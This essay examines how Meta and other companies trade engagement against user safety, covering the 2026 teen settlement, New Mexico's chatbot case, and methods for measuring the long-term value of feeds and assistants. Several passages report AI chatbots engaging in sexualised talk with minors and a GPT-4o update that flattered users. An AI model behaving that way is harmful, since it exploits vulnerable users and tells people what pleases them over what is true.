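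Around the 2020 election, Facebook briefly made the opposite choice. Its civic integrity team, which worked on elections and political harms, helped prepare the emergency "break-glass" measures that changed the feed during the academics' experiments. Some employees wanted to keep the changes favouring reliable news, but managers said they had always been temporary. Facebook had withdrawn some of the measures by January 6, 2021, and brought some back after the attack on the Capitol that day.

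In December 2020, Facebook dissolved its civic integrity team and moved the members to other teams. Frances Haugen, who had worked on the team, later called this a betrayal. Guy Rosen, the head of integrity, replied that the company had merged the team into a larger group so that its methods could be used beyond elections. The two accounts are compatible, because safety staff who work closely with a product team can influence its designs early but may lose the independence to oppose its managers.

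### What Meta agreed to in Oakland

The trial ended on August 26, eight days after it began, when Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years. The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. A separate deal with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age assurance architecture*. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

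About $12 billion is guaranteed. The remaining $5 billion or so depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound by similar restrictions and comparable payments, according to Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. Some limits on teenagers' use would also tighten, as the list of terms in California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) shows:

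| Default for users under 18 | Now agreed | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time limit | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6am | 10pm to 7am |

Only a parent can lift these limits. Meta must also block notifications to teenagers at night and during school hours, hide like counts from them, ban cosmetic-procedure filters for them, and answer 90% of their reports of harmful content within six hours. The settlement requires these features, which a launch review would otherwise have decided on, so Instagram can no longer reject a default limit on the grounds that it would reduce time spent.

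The link to rivals addresses another objection to such limits, that teenagers will go elsewhere. Meta (2026) argues that the protections will be fully effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. Julie Scelfo, the founder of Mothers Against Media Addiction, saw this appeal as an attempt to protect market share. Either motive would lead Meta to make the same request, which is reasonable because a limit on one app may only move the time to another.

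Some of the weaknesses that made "Take a Break" fail remain. Teenagers get a feed without personalization only if they choose it. Fairplay, a child advocacy group, objected that the settlement doesn't turn off the recommendation algorithms by default. The reminder's history suggests that few teenagers will use the option unless Instagram makes it prominent.

An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years, with access to staff, systems, raw data and internal documents. The auditor can take concerns directly to a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta has to write a plan to correct it, but it doesn't have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute welcomed the outside check but told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the reports confidential.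 If so, the public would still depend on Meta's own figures, although the settlement bars the company from making misleading statements about its safety features.

California's published list contains no terms specifically about AI chatbots. New Mexico stayed out of the agreement, and its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, that the agreement lacks his state's ban on romantic and sexualized chatbot conversations with minors. A daily limit on Instagram could reduce the time teenagers spend with a chatbot inside the app, but it doesn't control what the chatbot tells them. *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* (Whitford and Miller, 2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said on the day of the settlement that chatbots "pose a comparable concern".

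### Who set the rules for chatbots and minors

The best documents on how Meta made such decisions for its chatbots come from New Mexico's lawsuit, filed in 2023 over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. The state obtained internal emails and messages through the suit, and a court made some of them public in January 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that they indicate Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions after safety staff had warned that the companions were capable of sexual interactions. The state alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its integrity staff's recommendations.

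The messages date from early 2024, a few months before Meta opened its user-made characters to the public. According to Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots*, a February summary described Zuckerberg as wanting fewer restrictions than the safety teams had proposed and a framework based on "choice and non-censorship". He still wanted to block sexually explicit conversations for younger teens. Messages from March suggested that he opposed parental controls. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, warned that sexualized conversations could become a dominant use among teenagers and cause a backlash.

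Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages, so they show what employees understood his position to be. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone rejected the allegations and accused the state of relying on selected documents. In Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, Meta said parents had long been able to see whether their teens were chatting with AIs on Instagram. It also said it had announced further controls in October 2025 and had just paused teenagers' access to AI characters until those controls were ready. In that reply, Meta described what it did later but didn't explain why it had launched the characters without the controls.

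Other employees had also raised concerns. In a May 2025 letter to Meta, a group of state attorneys general quoted press reports that one employee had objected to "testing these capabilities on youth". The letter, published by the South Carolina Attorney General (2025), also cites reports that Meta's leaders wanted the assistant to be less "boring" and that Zuckerberg, having missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, was determined not to miss out again.

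In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz reported for Reuters on Meta's internal standards for chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages. It defined which responses staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. It permitted romantic or "sensual" conversations with children but prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. It also stated that acceptable responses weren't necessarily ideal.

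Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, as had its chief ethicist. This failure differed from the break reminder's because several departments had the chance to object, and the passage stayed in. Meta confirmed that the document was real and removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. Stone called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, and acknowledged that enforcement had been uneven. Later that month, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and discussions of self-harm, suicide and disordered eating.

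New Mexico's case produced the first court order on the subject. In March 2026, a jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed $375 million in penalties. Tech Policy Press's *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* reports that in August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that the platforms were a public nuisance and "a significant contributing cause" of a teen mental health crisis. He ordered Meta to establish the $567 million fund, restrict AI chatbots, and limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, about three hours a day. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) notes that the order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline, and that Meta plans to appeal.

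If the documents in New Mexico's case are representative of what happened, overruling safety staff is a failure that has already occurred with assistants. Its cause is less certain than it was for the break reminder. The recorded reason for Zuckerberg's position was users' freedom of choice, and no published message shows him weighing the restrictions against an engagement metric. The connection with metrics is clearer at OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI launched its flattering update to GPT-4o because users in the A/B test liked it, despite testers' doubts. Former xAI staff described warnings that went unheeded while Elon Musk was promoting "user active seconds".

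### Risk review by questionnaire

Meta has also changed how it reviews products before launch. For years, human reviewers assessed the privacy and social risks of new features and could demand changes. In May 2025, NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. The documents indicated that Meta was considering automating reviews even in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

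Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. There is a good case for this, because reviewers who no longer have to approve a new button colour can spend more time on a chatbot for teenagers, and software applies the same rule to every team.

The weakness is that people review a risk only if someone has already recognized it. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposed changes are seriously risky, and that the software sends 100 changes to human reviewers, including 16 of the risky ones. The reviewers have ten times as long for each change as they would if they read all 1,000, but nobody examines the other four risky changes. Whether this is better than the old system depends on how many of the 20 risky changes tired reviewers used to miss, and Meta has published no such comparison.

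A questionnaire is also less suited to a new version of an assistant than to a new feature. A team adding a camera filter knows what the filter does, but retraining a model may change more than the team intended. Each change in OpenAI's flattering update had looked beneficial on its own, so a team truthfully answering a questionnaire about any one of them would probably have reported a low risk. For models, reviewers need the results of tests on the final version, including tests for problems the team doesn't expect.

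### What leaks and lawsuits leave out

Much of this evidence comes from people with a reason to show Meta at its worst. Plaintiffs choose which documents to put before a court, whistleblowers copy what alarms them, and safety proposals that pass launch review without trouble rarely become news. If Meta had accepted 900 proposals and rejected 100, outsiders might see the same handful of rejections as if it had accepted 100 and rejected 900. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these documents how often integrity teams have their proposals rejected.

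Integrity teams also win sometimes. Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero and removed predicted downstream sharing from the ranking of civic and health posts. In September 2024 Instagram introduced Teen Accounts, which are private by default and remind teenagers to leave the app after 60 minutes a day. Those under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. According to Meta, 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the restrictions by April 2025, although the permission rule must account for some of that.

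Leaders have occasionally accepted a large fall in use. Zuckerberg told investors in early 2018 that showing fewer viral videos had cut time on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes per daily user. Even if the company hoped for healthier engagement later, this decision is hard to reconcile with Béjar's claim that Meta *consistently* put profit first.

Integrity teams' victories suggest that they do best when a change has little effect on activity or when outside pressure makes it harder to do nothing. Setting the angry reaction's weight to zero did not measurably reduce activity. The election measures were temporary and came during an emergency. Instagram introduced its default reminder nearly a year after dozens of states had sued, and Meta paused teenagers' access to AI characters shortly before the New Mexico trial. The hard case is a change that would reduce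 activity and that nobody outside the company is demanding, such as the rejected proposal to turn on "Take a Break" by default.

### A say before training

When safety staff discover a problem in an assistant after launch, they can ask for a new system prompt, tighter filters or its withdrawal from some users. These measures are useful in an emergency but blunt. Meta's pause took AI characters away from every teenager, including those who used them harmlessly. A new system prompt does not remove the behaviour the model has learned.

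Meta's chatbot standards mattered because they could influence what the models learned. Suppose annotators find a flirtatious reply more engaging than a neutral one 60% of the time. If the standards allow both, the reward model learns to score flirtation about 0.4 points higher, and reinforcement learning can amplify that small lead over thousands of conversations. If the standards forbid flirtation with minors, annotators reject the flirtatious reply every time, and the reward model learns to score it lower. Correcting the standards after launch doesn't change a model already trained on the old labels.

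Safety staff therefore need a say when the company writes the standards and chooses the reward, and again when it picks which candidate model to release. Objections are easiest to act on at the first stage, because nobody has yet spent months on training or promised a launch date. They are also hardest to prove then, because there is no model to test. If safety staff warn that rewarding longer conversations will make the assistant clingy, they can offer only a prediction, while the product team can point to expected growth. Small training runs can provide evidence, as Meta's experiment with heart reactions did when it exposed the repetitive goodbyes.

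A formal veto wouldn't solve everything, since the people who approved Meta's standards already had the chance to stop them. A veto would help more if the people holding it weren't responsible for engagement and had to record their reasons. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's promise to block launches over bad behaviour works unless they learn of launches that it stopped or delayed. An auditor with the access that the Oakland settlement grants could check those records, but only if regulators extended the auditor's job to cover assistants.

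## Measuring value over months instead of engagement over a week

Safety staff who object to a launch need evidence before it happens, when most of the evidence comes from short tests. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms to describe how companies test changes. A company typically tests a change for one to two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. It may also judge a team's work over 6 to 12 months by comparing other users with a holdout group that received none of the team's changes. Meta tested its AI characters for a week at a time.

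### What a week leaves out

A week-long test can show whether people use a new version more, but part of any early increase may come from novelty. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the appeal of a warm chatbot over a cold one shrank by more than half within twenty sessions.

Habit hides problems because people keep opening an app for a while after it stops being worth their time. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019), a randomly chosen group left Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Their well-being rose, and they used Facebook much less even after they were free to return. Some of their earlier use was probably habit, which a short test would have counted as value.

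Trust can also take months to fall. Someone who follows an assistant's bad advice about a lease may discover the mistake only when they move out, so they would still count as a satisfied user in a week-long test.

A short test can also miss serious harm to a few people, and so can a longer one if it includes too few users.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose a serious harm affects 0.10% of users, and a new version of an assistant raises that to 0.12%. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, each arm of the test needs about

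$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.0022}{0.0002^2} \approx 430{,}000$$

people. To detect a rise half as large, it needs about 1.6 million. By contrast, detecting a rise from 50% to 51% in the share of users who open the app on a given day takes only about 39,000 people per arm.

The company also has to measure the harm in all 430,000 people in each arm. If it relies on a survey that 2% of people answer, it has to invite 21.5 million per arm, and people in a crisis may be the least likely to reply. A classifier could check everyone's conversations, but its mistakes make the rise harder to detect. With 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the test would need about 5.4 million people per arm.

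Knowing who is at risk greatly reduces the number of people the company needs to measure. If all the harm falls on a known 1% of users and raises their rate from 10% to 12%, the company needs to measure only about 3,800 of them per arm. Each arm still has to include about 380,000 users to contain that many, but only the at-risk users need careful interviews. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similarly targeted YouTube change, which aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it rather than the average across all users.

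### Long tests that changed sign

*Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post that quotes the company's data scientists, describes a year-long Facebook experiment in which some users received only a few, highly relevant notifications. At first they used Facebook less, but their use slowly recovered, and after a year they were using it more than people who got the normal number. The data scientists think people who were interrupted less came back more often on their own. They don't give the size of the effect.

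Cunningham and colleagues collected two similar reversals:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality measures from ranking | After one month, impressions were about 0.4% higher | After two years, overall activity was lower |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was 0.5% lower | After three months, watch time had recovered and exceeded the holdout's |

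A manager who saw only the early result would have made the wrong decision in all three cases, even judging by use alone.

A reversal happens when a change has an immediate effect and also slowly alters how people behave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sending fewer messages cuts visits by 1% at once, while growing goodwill eventually adds 1.5%. After $t$ months the net effect, in percent, is

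$$\Delta(t) = -1 + 1.5\,(1-e^{-t/3})$$

After a week the loss is still about 0.9%. It disappears after 3.3 months and becomes a gain of about 0.5% after a year.

Google found curves of roughly this shape in how people learn to notice or ignore search ads. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that what people learned depended on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked. Showing more ads can look profitable in a short test, before users have learned to ignore them. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, with good results for users and the business.

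Long tests don't always reverse short-term results. When Facebook gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2018, their time on the platform was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. Similarly, *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) studied a random group of Facebook users who had seen no ads in their feeds for up to nine years, and found that they valued Facebook no more or less than other users did. Companies also have a reason to publicize cases in which restraint paid off, so outsiders can't tell how common reversals are.

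### Separating what the product does from how people have changed

In a long test, seasonal shifts and other changes to the product can hide a slow effect. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, solved this by ending the test with a period when both groups get the same product. Any difference that remains must come from changes in the users during the earlier months.

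The drawback is that the result is available only at the end. Google therefore also picked a new random group each day to see the new version for that day only, and compared them with people who had seen it for months. Both groups were using the same product, so the comparison gave a running measure of the effect of longer exposure.

A company could use this design to test an assistant's proactive messages. It would withhold them from a random 1% of users for six months, then stop them for everyone in the test for four weeks and count who still comes back. If people who had received the messages return at a lower rate than those who hadn't, the messages have used up goodwill. If they return at a higher rate, they may have found the messages valuable or just formed a habit, so the company would also have to ask them about loneliness and regret.

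The company could use the same design to test whether flattery changes people's tastes. One group would use a more flattering assistant for months and the other a less flattering one, and then both would switch to the same candid assistant. If the first group rated the candid assistant's answers lower, the flattery would have made them less willing to hear criticism. To test the effects of memory, the company could give the holdout group an assistant that doesn't remember past conversations and compare how often each group accepts a correction.

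### Surveys turned into predictions

Long tests help a company choose between finished versions, but the company also needs a better target than engagement when building those versions. The most common alternative is to survey people. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. Engineers weight the answers to correct for who responds, then train a small model on them and add its predictions to the value model, as YouTube does with its satisfaction surveys.

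Meta's new model guessed users' interests with a precision of 63.2%, up from 48.3% for its earlier rules. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. But a video that matches someone's interests can still keep them up too late.

What a ranking system learns from a survey depends on how the question is worded. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, also at Meta, asked people how likely they were to come back for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding the answers to a model that predicts whether someone returns the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Adding answers about whether a video was worth their time did not improve accuracy. In a 14-day test, ranking with the question about coming back increased sessions per user by 0.03% and reduced "not interested"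 feedback by 2.6%.

Seeing less unwanted content benefits users. But a survey question chosen because it predicts return visits is still a proxy for engagement, and someone with a compulsive habit could truthfully answer "very likely". Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish longer-term value.

A company should wait before asking users about its assistant's advice, because Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that an immediate survey would reward flattery. A month later, the company could ask a random sample of users whether they followed the advice, what happened and whether they would do the same again. Answers to questions about events, such as "Have you spoken to your sister since?", would depend less on how the assistant made the user feel. Even so, a user who never hears the sister's side may remain pleased with bad advice.

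If the company then trains a model to predict these answers and uses its predictions as a reward, over-optimization becomes possible again. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's real answers. It would be safer to keep some survey questions out of training and use them only to check the result.

### Ratings that do not depend on the reader

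A quality rating gives an item the same score for every user. Paid raters can assign it, as they do for Google's search results, or a classifier trained on their labels can. In Facebook's long holdout, users whose feeds were ranked without some of these ratings eventually became less active, which is evidence that the ratings help. Workshop participants generally believed that many quality measures increase retention, although the items with the highest predicted engagement were often low quality.

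For an assistant, the equivalent is a rating by someone who has nothing to gain from the answer. A doctor could grade health advice for accuracy, and someone outside a quarrel could judge whether the assistant considered the other person. A flattered user would then no longer be the judge. Using these raters costs more than counting clicks, and raters who see only one answer will miss effects that build up over months.

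### Approval from both sides

Another approach, called bridging, rewards posts that people from opposed groups like. Suppose 90% of liberals and 10% of conservatives approve of one post, while 45% of each group approve of another. The first post has the higher average approval, 50% to 45%. But if the system scores each post by its approval in the group that likes it less, the second wins, 45% to 10%. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality. X's Community Notes uses a similar rule to choose which corrections to show.

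In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues tested this idea and four others on people's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds. They held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, the 9,386 people who had agreed to take part each got either their normal feeds or feeds that a browser extension had rearranged using one of the five methods.

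| Method | What it did | Effect on dislike of the other party, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank bridging | Raised posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Reduction, not statistically clear |
| Uprank bridging, downrank toxic | Also lowered insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging stereotypes | Swapped political posts for ones that defy party stereotypes | Reduction, not statistically clear |
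| Diverse approval | Swapped political posts for ones both parties would value | Reduction, not statistically clear |
| Add news | Inserted stories from 95 credible, varied sources | −0.044 |

Across all five methods, the reduction was 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they cooled towards their own. Participants spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. So at least on X, the company could apparently have had a less divisive feed and more use at the same time.

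The effect on polarization is small and only just statistically significant, and it was one of ten main outcomes. With ten unrelated outcomes, at least one would cross the 5% significance threshold by chance about 40% of the time. But all five methods had effects in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect on X, so the effect is probably real. Well-being and knowledge of the news did not measurably change.

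Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly those who got added news or posts that challenged stereotypes. By contrast, Northwestern University (2026) reports that in an experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network, a more diverse feed reduced exposure to toxic posts over two months, and that users with this feed enjoyed the platform more after the election than those with an engagement-based feed. Bluesky's users lean left, so they may already have been meeting fewer political opponents there.

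Other users don't see a private answer, so the company would have to recruit raters with opposing views to judge it. For a question about the minimum wage, the company could reward answers that both sides consider fair. For a quarrel, the test could be whether the other person would also accept the assistant's account. The method suits questions of fairness better than questions of fact, since both sides can approve of something false.

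### Telling the feed what to show

Users could also state what they want, but few use the controls, so the default matters a lot. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when doing so was optional, but 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default.

Language models make it possible to replace settings with ordinary requests. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, describe a system at Meta that lets people type or say what they want to see, including to Meta AI. It keeps a written profile of their wishes, and a language model scores how well each post $v$ fits the profile $S$. The system removes posts that score too low and ranks the rest by

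$$s = \alpha\,\hat y_{v|S} + (1-\alpha)\,\hat y_{u,v}$$

where $\hat y_{v|S}$ is the fit with the profile, $\hat y_{u,v}$ is the usual engagement prediction for user $u$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the stated wishes count.

Meta's ordinary predictions contained very little information about users' wishes. The predicted chance that a user would press "show less" was almost the same for posts that matched their profile as for posts that contradicted it (0.208 and 0.199 at the 90th percentile).

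In an A/B test lasting several months, users with the new system dismissed 1.70% fewer posts, disliked 2.74% fewer, and consumed 0.16% more content on new interests. Offering better feedback buttons without changing the ranking produced none of these gains, so the company has to act on what people tell it. However, the test covered only one-tap buttons with reasons written by a language model, such as a topic or style the user might want less of, and not typed requests or conversations with Meta AI. Xu and colleagues also concede that few people will give input, and everyone else keeps roughly the feed they had.

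Alibaba tested free-form requests on a shopping homepage. *Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that over three months, negative feedback fell by 0.71%, the variety of products people clicked on rose by 1.44%, and sales rose by 1.40%. About 57% of the requests were about what people did not want, which is hard to express through clicks.

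A company should measure whether its assistant still follows requests such as "stop complimenting me" later. It could count how often users have to repeat such requests, and check a sample of conversations a month after the first request.

### What assistant companies publish

Meta, OpenAI and Chai have mostly published data on how much people use their assistants and whether they immediately approve of the responses. Slingshot comes closest to measuring benefit because it used a depression questionnaire, but it had no randomized comparison.

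None of these accounts reports whether users were better off after several months with a new version than with the old one. Academic trials of chatbots have measured loneliness and attachment, but only over weeks, and usually with a model the researchers set up themselves.

### Guardrails that a small test cannot pass

A company could add welfare to its guardrail metrics, for example by limiting any rise in dependence, regret or harmful advice. But if it blocks a launch only when a test finds a statistically significant increase in harm, a small, careless test would be the easiest way to get a launch approved. With 20,000 people per arm, a rise in the rate of harm from 0.10% to 0.12% would reach significance only about 9% of the time, so the launch would usually pass.

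The better rule requires the company to show that any rise is below the limit. If the limit is 0.02 percentage points, the test needs about 390,000 people per arm even when the new version does no harm. For rare harms, companies will often have to rely on stress tests before launch and keep a holdout afterwards.

A guardrail also needs several measures, because they can move in opposite directions. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, people became less hostile to the other party but enjoyed their feeds slightly less. A more candid assistant could improve people's decisions but get lower ratings from them.

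General well-being is a poor choice for the main guardrail because ranking changes hardly affect it. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" ranking was supposed to improve well-being, but when the company surveyed 100,000 people in 2018, it found no difference in well-being between people who had the new ranking and a six-month holdout. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically shift such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Narrower questions, such as whether someone has had unwanted contact or regretted following advice, are more likely to show an effect.

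### Checks from outside

*Better Feeds* (2025), a guide from KGI, a policy institute at Georgetown University, proposes that platforms publish the combined results of their holdout experiments, have an independent party audit them, and measure harm to groups at risk. These proposals would work for assistants too. An auditor would need to see how the company assigned users to groups and which measures it chose in advance, since a company that tracks fifty outcomes can usually find one that improved.

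Outsiders can also survey people about whether they regret their time on a platform. KGI's *Long Term User Value* (2025) recommends such surveys because regret among many users is a sign that the platform isn't serving their long-term preferences. An annual survey could use the same questions for Meta AI, Muse, Grok and ChatGPT. It would not show what caused any differences between them, because different people choose each product.

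Researchers can run their own experiments to identify causes. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to browser-extension experiments like those of Piccardi and Stray and their colleagues. An extension could also change an assistant's answers on a website, with the user's consent. It would not work in the phone apps where most social media use takes place, a limit Stray and colleagues also faced.

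### Obstacles, and one advantage

Surveys miss people who have quit, and weighting the answers corrects only for differences the company can measure. Paying a panel to answer regularly, as Partnership on AI suggested for feeds, would produce better data over time, but people who accept payment to discuss their chats may differ from people who keep theirs secret.

Privacy is a harder problem for assistants than for feeds because a useful follow-up question has to refer to the conversation. A message asking how someone's divorce is going, for example, could appear on a shared screen. The company could let the user's device choose the question and return only the answer, which would also work for an encrypted assistant.

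Long tests are expensive because the company may have to keep an old model running for a holdout group, and they leave some users without improvements. Models also change so quickly that a year-long test may measure the combined effect of a company's updates instead of the effect of any single one. Google dealt with this by using its few long studies to find short-term measures that predict the long-term effect. An assistant's maker could look for similar measures, but it would need to run the long studies first.

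Assistants are easier to test than feeds in one respect. If 1% of a network's users get a calmer feed, nearly all the comments they read still come from people with the old feed, and publishers won't have adapted to the new one. Stray and colleagues expect their methods would have a larger effect if a platform applied them to everyone, but their experiment could not measure this. One user's private conversation with an assistant barely affects anyone else's, so a test on 1% of users comes close to showing what would happen if everyone got the change.

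The separation is incomplete. Grok's public replies reach people in both groups, and a company that trains its next model on everyone's chats mixes the two groups' data. If an assistant replaces some of a user's conversations with friends, those friends are affected too, and some of them will be in the control group.
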